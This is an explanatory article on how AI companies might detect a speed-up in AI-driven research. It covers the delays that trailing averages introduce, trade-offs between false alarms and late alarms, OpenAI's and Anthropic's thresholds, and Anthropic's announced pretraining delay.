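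A fixed historical baseline makes the rule harder to reinterpret, but a change in how progress is measured could still trigger it. The deck puts algorithmic progress at about 2.5-fold a year, so three years' worth is 15.6-fold. At the Rosetta Stone paper's rate of sixfold a year, 18 months would bring 14.7-fold progress, just short of that threshold.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. One sign that AI self-improvement has reached the framework's "critical" level is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold speed-up would be hard to mistake for noise, but a threshold that high leaves little time to prepare.

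*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop at CSET whose participants didn't agree on strong policy recommendations. It reports that several companies have frameworks that use automated AI research as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but that these frameworks are at an early stage. It proposes a range of indicators rather than one threshold, including a ladder of research skills that starts with engineering, followed by experiments, generating ideas and leading a research programme. The time models take to climb each rung could give some warning of when they will reach the top, though the workshop organisers knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs.

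They also suggest that companies share sensitive data with governments and release less detailed figures to the public. Strict legal requirements could backfire by making companies more guarded in informal conversations. New data may not settle the debate, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, which is a good reason to agree on the calculation before the results come in.

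### How averaging delays the alarm

Suppose the pace of progress doubles today and stays there. After six months, a trailing 12-month average covers six months at the old pace and six at the new one, so it shows 1.5 times the old pace. It reaches 2 only after a full year, when the developer has already made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The general formula is:

measured pace = 1 + (r − 1) × m/w

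Here r is the new pace relative to the old one, m is the number of months since the change, and w is the length of the averaging window in months. The formula applies until m reaches w. If the pace triples, the 12-month average reaches twice the old pace after six months.

Reporting adds more delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the information in each can be up to 30 days old at publication. If the average reached 2 just after one report's cut-off date, the public might not learn of it until 19 months after the pace doubled. Anthropic could shorten the delay by acting on an expected doubling, as its rule allows. It also has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

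Ability tests can avoid the averaging delay because a company can run them as soon as a model is ready. In Anthropic's CoBench, models diagnose problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff, but the link between that score and real research is a judgement.

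### False alarms and late ones

A shorter window gives an earlier warning but makes random errors matter more. The table assumes that scores normally rise by 14 points a year and that the 95% interval for each score is 3.5 points either way, similar to the ECI's interval for Claude Fable 5. The observer compares one score from the start of the window with one from the end.

| Window | False alarm per check, threshold of 1.5 | False alarm per check, threshold of 2 | Months for a true doubling to show as 1.5 | Months to show as 2 |
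| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 0.3% | Below 0.01% | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 8% | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 months | 24% | 8% | 1.5 | 3 |

Checking every quarter with a three-month window and a threshold of 2 would produce at least one false alarm in roughly 30% of years. The real rate would be higher, because this figure leaves out irregular release dates and disagreements about which models to include. A threshold of 2 would also miss about half of all true doublings on any one check, because random error will put the estimate below 2 about half the time even once the window contains only fast months.

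The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If acting late would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of a real speed-up exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Companies have an incentive to demand more certainty than this, because they pay for an unnecessary pause themselves, while everyone shares the harm from a late one.

Two thresholds would handle this better than one. With a six-month window, an alarm at 1.5 catches 92% of doublings in pace once the window is full. If the chance of a doubling was 10% beforehand, an alarm raises it to about 55%. That is easily enough to justify an outside review or extra disclosure, but a long pause might need stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy mentions the possibility of earlier thresholds with less demanding measures, but doesn't set any.

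### Pacing measures in late 2026

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on pretraining loss would avoid averaging, because a developer would only have to check whether a model had reached a given loss. But the limits would not cover gains from reinforcement learning, and the companies would first have to agree on a common test set.

Anthropic has instead slowed some of its own work. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

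The 14-day wait probably slows progress very little. If a new model would raise the progress multiplier from 1.7 to 1.8, working with the old model for two more weeks would set the company back by less than a day. The setback would be larger if the new model raised the multiplier by much more, but that is also when extra time for testing would be most useful.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of its length. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors haven't stopped. But the estimate covers only timing, so it leaves out the value of any security and alignment work that Anthropic finishes before training begins.
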